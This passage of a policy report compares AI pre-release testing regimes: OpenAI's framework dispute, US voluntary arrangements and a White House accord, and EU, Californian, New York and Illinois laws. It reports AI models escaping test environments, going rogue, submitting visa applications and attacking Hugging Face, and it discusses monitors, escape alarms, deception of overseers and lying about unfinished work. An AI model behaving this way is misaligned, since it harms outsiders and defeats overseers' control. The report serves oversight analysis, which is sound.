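Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own frameworks, which makes some of these promises enforceable. Within weeks, according to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required.

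OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

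OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are required only for a model that combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. The dispute was unresolved when Fortune reported it on 10 February.

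OpenAI may well be right about what it meant, and it was more cautious than it needed to be in treating the model as "High" without proof. But it published the clarification with the model, so outsiders couldn't have known beforehand how narrowly it read its promise. An enforceable promise is much weaker if the company can decide what it means on the day of the release. A framework that said exactly which safeguards apply at each level would have avoided the argument.

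### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson led the work on the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches during three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports his argument that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that the inevitable failures were becoming more serious as models improved. As an example, he said OpenAI had failed to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

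David Robinson, who was a safety lead at OpenAI, described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He blamed the rush from one launch to the next and told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

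In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* by Constantin (2026), OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. OpenAI had shelved a planned Astra launch that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which gives this some support and shows that the company does not always put launches first. But in June its on-call staff had let a cybersecurity test continue after an alert, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within weeks.

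As these reports describe it, Robinson's criticism is about pace and care, not false system cards. He could therefore be right even though OpenAI came first in the White House study and shares the top grade for risk assessment in the index. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture. Robinson saw how OpenAI produced the system cards, so his view on safety culture deserves weight, though he is one person and other staff may disagree.

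### Which promises can outsiders verify?

Companies keep their promises to publish something more often than their other promises. The five companies in the index that have frameworks all reported testing their flagship models for several severe risks, and four named outside testers. Promises to publish are relatively easy to keep, and anyone can notice when a company breaks them.

Promises about the quality of the tests are much harder to verify. A company may report that it tested a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, but outsiders can't tell whether its testers gave up too early. The institute says it must assume that official reports are truthful, and it can't grade how well companies protect their models' weights because they rarely disclose enough.

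Nobody can check whether a company will keep a promise to pause until it has a model that it ought to hold back. Even then, outsiders may not know that it has one if the model is still internal. To check, they would need access like METR's at Anthropic and OpenAI, and they would need it while the company was deciding whether to pause.

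## What has the US federal government agreed with the companies?

The US federal government has arranged some access to AI models while their developers are still deciding whether to release them. Separately, six companies have promised the government that they will have their safety controls audited. All of these arrangements are voluntary.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What testers or auditors check | When | What the public gets to see |
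|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since 2026 | New models, for example their skills in hacking, biology and chemistry | Before and after release | Whatever CAISI or the developer chooses to publish |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to join; the government has not named them | Hacking ability, against a classified benchmark | Up to 30 days before release to "trusted partners" | Nothing so far |
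| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Whether each company's own controls work | No date for finishing an audit | No duty to publish |

### CAISI's testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. CAISI extended the arrangement to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026.

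The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes two gaps in the 2024 agreements. They did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and they did not include every frontier company. The 2026 additions narrow the second gap, though Meta is not among the five companies.

The first gap makes it hard to know how much CAISI does. The Future of Life Institute's index lists CAISI among the named testers of GPT-5.5 but not of Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's agreement was well over a year old by then. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI skipped that model or tested it without Anthropic naming CAISI as a tester.

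### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had rejected a more ambitious draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns.

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives three departments 60 days to set up a testing scheme, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA doing much of the work. It has four steps:

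1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defences.

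This is close to what Anthropic did in April, when it offered Mythos Preview only to partners that maintain important software. The government's 30 days end before the first trusted partner gets the model, which may be well before the public release that many summaries count from. The earlier timing is an advantage because a flaw found then has had less chance to hurt anyone outside the company.

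However, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could give the government three days and still meet the framework's terms as the order describes them. Thirty days would be generous by current standards, given that METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1.

The review may also start too late to prevent harm inside the company. Anthropic's employees began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the company announced the partners' access on 7 April. If the framework had existed then, a 30-day review could have started no earlier than 8 March, 12 days after internal use began.

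This part of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay away, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear who will do some of the technical work.

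The order never mentions CAISI, which would have been an obvious candidate because it had been testing models for almost two years. The government must consult CAISI's parent agency, NIST, about the scheme as a whole, but the NSA director does not have to consult NIST about which models are covered.

### What the administration has kept secret

A White House official quoted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) said that the agencies had met their 1 August deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House still had not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing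 AI models remains hidden*.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then went to court, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains. In September the group narrowed its request to four things:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse
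- documents identifying the trusted partners
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse

On 30 October, the government said it could not release any part of the 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that it had found on its AI pre-release review framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

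The government had to supply an index of the records, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. It is withholding the document under three exemptions, which broadly cover classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged internal discussions.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, but Protect Democracy had not asked for it. There seems to be much less reason to keep the public from knowing which law the government is relying on, or what a company agrees to when it joins. Unless the participants are named, a hospital buying an AI product can't find out whether the product's developer takes part.

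### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord at the White House with six technology executives: the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had got out of their test environments.

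The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of the accord's text. The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These controls should deal with cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models don't hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. The second is an internal team that checks whether the controls work, and the third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

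Suppose a company's first layer includes an automated monitor that should raise an alarm when an AI agent reaches the internet without permission. The internal team might simulate an escape to see whether the alarm goes off, and the auditor might repeat the test or examine the records of real alarms. If the alarm failed, the board committee would have to make sure someone fixed it.

The weak point is that the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had monitors for its models' reasoning but had not applied them to the tests in which the attack began. An auditor could have found that every monitor worked as intended and still missed the problem. A good auditor would probably have asked why some tests had no monitor, but the accord does not require the auditor to judge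 whether the controls are sufficient.

The accord also does not specifically require tests before release, and it sets no level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. On the second point it is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, whose signatories promised not to deploy models that exceeded their own risk thresholds. It is firmer than the Seoul commitments in giving a board committee a definite job and in calling for controls during training, when some of the worst incidents of 2026 began. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate".

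No public body enforces the accord, and it sets no penalty for breaking it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and bills on testing are already before Congress.

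### Deadlines in December and January

The accord had no dates. Trump assigned the follow-up to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its first action, in October, was to tell AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the task force acted after an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing.

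The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Emil Michael, a defence official and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, and has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI.

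On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on deadlines for the accord. The list of companies included SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI itself. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

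These dates are useful because anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by New Year, provided that the company announces the name. But the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so the auditors may at first have few standards to apply. The board committees may also meet before the auditors have found anything, since even the most limited kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe can take a few months.

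The pledges remain voluntary, and no date says when the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out. Several other matters are also open:

- The accord does not require a company to publish the audit, or even a summary of it.
- It does not define who counts as an independent auditor, which was Desai's objection in September.
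- It does not list the models that an auditor must examine, so an auditor might see only the best-known product.
- It calls for the company to fix the problems that an auditor finds, but sets no time limit and does not say whether a release has to wait.

The minimum standards could settle some of this, but they are "internal" standards, so they may differ between the six companies. One company might hire a team to read its logs for a year while another pays for two weeks of testing through an API, and both could truthfully say they had hired an external auditor. The accord commits the companies to meeting regularly to work on standards, which gives them a chance to agree on common ones.

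### Britain's early access to American models

Before October 2026, the federal government also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release. It then reversed the decision, according to an 11 October *Telegraph* report that Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither the two companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters.

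It is unclear when Washington made the request and whether the companies followed it. AISI had access to at least one new model this year, since its results appear in the system card OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A government might reasonably want its own agencies to be first to examine a model that can break into well-protected systems. Every additional tester is another place from which somebody could steal information about the model.

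But AISI also tests for misaligned behaviour, such as Astra's unprompted attacks on outsiders in simulated exercises, whereas the American framework measures only how well a model can hack. If AISI had to wait until after release to test a model, customers would already be using it when the results arrived.

The episode also shows that a voluntary arrangement has little protection. Developers chose to give AISI early access, and a request from their own government could have ended it. After the reversal, they are again free to cooperate with AISI, but this administration or a later one could repeat the request.

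### Speed and expertise against secrecy and discretion

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. The agencies completed their testing framework within 60 days of the order, far less time than ISO and IEC have needed for their red-teaming standard. The government can also revise an informal arrangement when models change, without waiting for Congress. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president defended the accord on similar grounds, preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

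Cooperation also combines knowledge that neither side has alone. The companies understand their models and can explain strange results. The NSA presumably knows much more than they do about how hostile states attack computer networks, and it can build tests from information that it could never give to a company or a private auditor. To put the findings to use, the order sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs, so a hospital could fix a weakness before a model that can exploit it becomes widely available.

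These are good arguments for having the NSA test hacking ability, but they are less persuasive as a defence of the whole approach, because hacking is only one of the risks. A model that often deceived its users but was a mediocre hacker would never become a covered frontier model, so the government would have no reason under the order to examine it. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against outside threats. The accord mentions alignment but leaves the companies to monitor it. CAISI's agreements could fill some of the gap, but the public can't tell whether they do.

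Officials also have wide discretion. The NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. Early access to a powerful model could be worth a lot to a business, but the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company that suspected it of favouring a rival would have no standard to cite.

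A voluntary scheme may also be less optional than it looks. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes how much machinery it creates. The administration has separately used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw models, so a developer might join the framework partly to avoid similar treatment. This could make the framework more effective than its wording suggests, but companies would be responding to pressure with no written limits.

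The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes that would leave the benchmark classified. Research centres that do secret work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the NSA's evaluation standards, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. Government agencies would still make the final decisions. An extra assessor would take time and money, but these centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and defence contracts, and they don't depend on AI developers for funding. The centres could also report publicly on whether the NSA had applied its threshold consistently, without revealing any test questions.

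## Which laws require testing before release?

The European Union and three US states have passed binding laws, which go further than the US federal government's voluntary agreements with AI companies. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to test frontier models for both dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour. California requires large developers to write a safety framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In those states, a test becomes compulsory mainly because the company has promised in its framework to run it. South Korea requires developers of very large systems to assess the systems' risks, but says little about how. China requires tests before a public launch, mostly to check whether a service produces forbidden content.

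| | EU: AI Act | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | South Korea: AI Basic Act | China: generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California | As in California | Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
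| What must be tested | Systemic risks, by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | What the company's framework promises on catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California, from 2028 | Risks over the system's life; no set tests | Mainly the content of answers |
| What must exist before release | Under the Code of Practice: framework, full risk assessment, report to the AI Office | Published framework and transparency report | The same, plus a registration statement | Transparency report and registration statement; framework from 2028 | No set document | Security assessment and filing with regulators |
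| Outside review | Under the Code: independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Not required | Not required | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Not required | Regulators review the filing |
| Incident reporting | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in New York | A system for monitoring and responding to incidents | Prompt reporting of illegal content |
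| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in New York | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Set by other laws |
| Date of effect | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 22 January 2026 | 15 August 2023 |

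### The EU's duty to evaluate models

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the European market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (basic calculations), a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

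Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of the evaluation, developers must conduct and document adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers.

The reference to the state of the art makes this duty stronger than its American counterparts, because the Commission can compare a company's tests with the best available methods instead of with the company's own promises. But the duty is hard to apply, because many of the most important tests, including those for deception, have no standardised protocols yet.

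Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't say when the evaluation must happen. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, mentions evaluation before a model first goes on the market. The clearest deadlines are in the Code of Practice.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says a model counts as on the market even if its developer only builds it into its own system and then sells that system or puts it into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not those of models with systemic risk. A company might therefore have to meet the Act's duties before its staff in Europe used such a model. If only its staff in California used it, the EU's rules would probably not apply yet. Whether they applied to Anthropic's six weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview could depend on where the employees were.

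### A voluntary code for a compulsory duty

The Code of Practice describes in detail how developers can comply with Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The Article's duties are enforceable, but following the Code is voluntary. A company that rejects the Code must still evaluate its model and, if no European harmonised standard covers the matter, show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

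The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers systemic risk. Signatories write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The framework must define risk tiers, list the safeguards each tier would need, and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. For example, a new developer that notifies the Commission on 19 January and plans a release for 1 March must confirm its framework by 15 February.

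During development, signatories run quick evaluations at points they have chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. These can be simple automated tests. Before release, a signatory has to complete a full assessment, which has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks that the model could pose.
2. Analyse each of them, including by testing the model.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
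4. If they are not, add safeguards and go through the process again.

Even the EU lets the company define what is acceptable instead of setting a pass mark. But the company has to justify its criteria to a regulator, which a purely voluntary framework would not require.

The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control includes misaligned behaviour, because the Code counts deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the ways people could lose control of it. Evaluations under the Code are also meant to cover a model's propensities, not just its capabilities. A developer following the Code therefore has to test whether its model deceives its overseers as well as whether it can help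 build a weapon.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code also requires testers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, to avoid underestimating the model and to limit its opportunities to deceive them during the test. Their efforts must match what likely misusers could do, for example by giving the model more computing time or better tools. Several companies' own frameworks contain no such promise.

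### The report to the AI Office

The company puts the results in a Model Report, which it normally has to give the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and describes its evaluations and safeguards. It also includes a few randomly chosen samples of the model's output from each relevant evaluation. These should make it harder for a company to hide a poor test behind a good average score, because officials can check, for example, whether an obvious lie was scored as honest.

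A company acting in good faith can submit an interim report first and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one. In that case, customers may already be using the model when the AI Office receives the complete evidence.

The public may see much less than the AI Office does. The Code asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute found no framework from Mistral, although the company signed the Code. Mistral may have given the AI Office documents that outsiders can't read, so this doesn't prove that it broke its promise. American state law makes publication one of the main duties, so the public can probably learn more from a Californian transparency report, even though the European regulator can examine more.

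### When outsiders must test

Signatories also have to bring in independent evaluators, who should have relevant expertise and follow strict security rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if it has shown that its model is comparably safe to another model, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

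For the first exception, the model must be "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code. Under the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks. The exception saves scarce evaluators from repeating nearly identical work. It suits capability tests better than tests of misaligned behaviour, because two models with the same benchmark scores can behave very differently.

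The second exception could apply often if many companies compete for the same few evaluators. The Code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days as one way to search. If no suitable evaluator responds, the company can proceed without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A company has some reason to offer terms that a good evaluator would refuse, so the AI Office would need to check the terms as well as whether anyone accepted them.

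The Code is also vague about how much access outside evaluators should have. Its examples of adequate access include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. A company could bring in outside evaluators, as required, without giving them enough access to reach a reliable conclusion.

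### Who signed, and who enforces

The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, includes Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to testing. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so it must show in another way that it meets Article 55.

The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the first year as a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office without penalties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine its developer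 and restrict the model's availability.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. These are sensible first steps, but the office would still have much to do before it could find a company's tests inadequate.

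A shortage of staff could slow the work. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had backed a proposal for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or exempts models that are no longer near the frontier, its evaluators may have very little time for each model.

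The Hugging Face attack happened just before the new powers began. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complains that the EU learned of the attack from a company's blog post, and he wants the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

The Code now gives signatories deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when they learn of it. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Good monitoring matters more than a short deadline, because a company that took three months to discover what its model had done could still report on time.

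### The postponed rules are different ones

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to address cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of human control. The rules whose delay was reported in July 2026 are for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that some of them will now apply from December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2028.

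The two sets of rules can affect the same product. If a recruitment company builds its software on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has to meet the model duties now, but the rules for the recruitment software take effect later.

### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) leaves the choice of tests to the developer. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, and reviews the results before a release or extensive internal use. The law sets no minimum number of tests and no passing score.

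By the time it makes a new model available, the company must also publish a transparency report, which can take the form of a system card. The report summarises the assessments the company carried out under its framework, their results and how far outsiders were involved. A company can meet this requirement even if no outsiders took part.

The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The framework therefore has to address misaligned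 behaviour only if it could lead to a disaster of this size. A company could ignore a model's habit of lying about unfinished work, unless the habit was a sign that the model might also evade control.

The law focuses on public releases but also covers internal use. A company has to explain in its framework how it manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It also has to send summaries of any assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't see these summaries.

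The duty to report incidents is narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but three of the four kinds involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that, outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might qualify as the fourth kind, since ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the agents mostly exploited flaws in its systems instead of deceiving the company, so it is not certain that OpenAI had to report the attack, even though it was one of the worst incidents of 2026.

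California's attorney general can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation if the company breaks its framework, fails to report an incident or publishes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty. A company accused of making a misleading statement has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

### New York and Illinois

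New York signed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and later replaced much of the text. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final signature to 27 March 2026. The new text copies most of California's wording, including the definition of catastrophic risk.

CSIS, an American think tank, sees a wider pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while modest ones that reflect what the industry already does have become law. This explains why the three state laws look so much like the companies' voluntary practices. They turn a common practice into a duty without deciding how good it has to be:

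- **California** requires the framework in section 22757.12(a) of its Business and Professions Code. Section 22757.15(a) penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".
- **New York** requires the framework in section 1421(1) of its General Business Law, and section 1427(1) penalises the same failure. The company has to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California asks how it "approaches" them.
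- **Illinois** requires the framework in section 10(a) of its Act and penalises the same failure in section 25(a). The framework duty begins in 2028.

The words "in detail" could make a practical difference. A Californian framework might say only that the company tests for loss of control, while a reader of a New York framework could reasonably expect to learn what kinds of tests the company runs and what result would cause concern. An earlier bill from the New York State Senate required enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed its own protocol. The final law omits this requirement, though a good description would allow much the same check.

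New York will also have a new office within its Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets this office make rules, including additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could perhaps require companies to disclose how many times they ran each test, but its power to order more testing is much less clear. Large developers also have to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but the form covers details such as owners, addresses and contacts, not test results.

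Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the most significant difference between the three laws.

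However, the audit covers compliance with the law's framework and disclosure rules. The auditor must say whether the company has "substantially complied", but doesn't have to test its models or judge whether they are safe. A company with a weak framework could therefore receive an excellent audit. Audits should still expose some failures. For example, an auditor who compared the framework with test logs could discover that the company had skipped half of the test runs it promised, which nobody could learn from the system card.

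Companies may struggle to find qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI researchers may have no experience of formal audits. Companies have until 2028 to find or train people with both kinds of expertise. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that a company could eventually comply with an equivalent federal regime instead, but only if that regime also required independent audits.

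### Trust, but verify

In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the thinking behind SB 53. They argue that a government can avoid acting too early or too late by trusting companies to design their own safety practices, because the companies have most of the expertise, and letting public bodies verify the companies' claims. The resulting evidence can then support better laws.

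This is a good argument for starting with frameworks, but SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, and the attorney general can go to court. The law gives neither of them a power like the Commission's to evaluate a model, and it doesn't require an outside audit. Protected employees may report violations, which could turn out to be the most effective check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that, without stronger third-party verification, the state will probably enforce the law only in egregious cases.

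The Carnegie report acknowledges that SB 53 is only a first step. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape the law's effect. That may be the easiest of these choices to improve, since more precise promises give everyone, including courts, something definite to check and make disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex less likely.

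### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The general duty is broad enough to include misaligned behaviour, but the Act doesn't mention deception or require developers to test for it. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, and the maximum fine of 30 million won would hardly matter to a company that can afford to train such a system.

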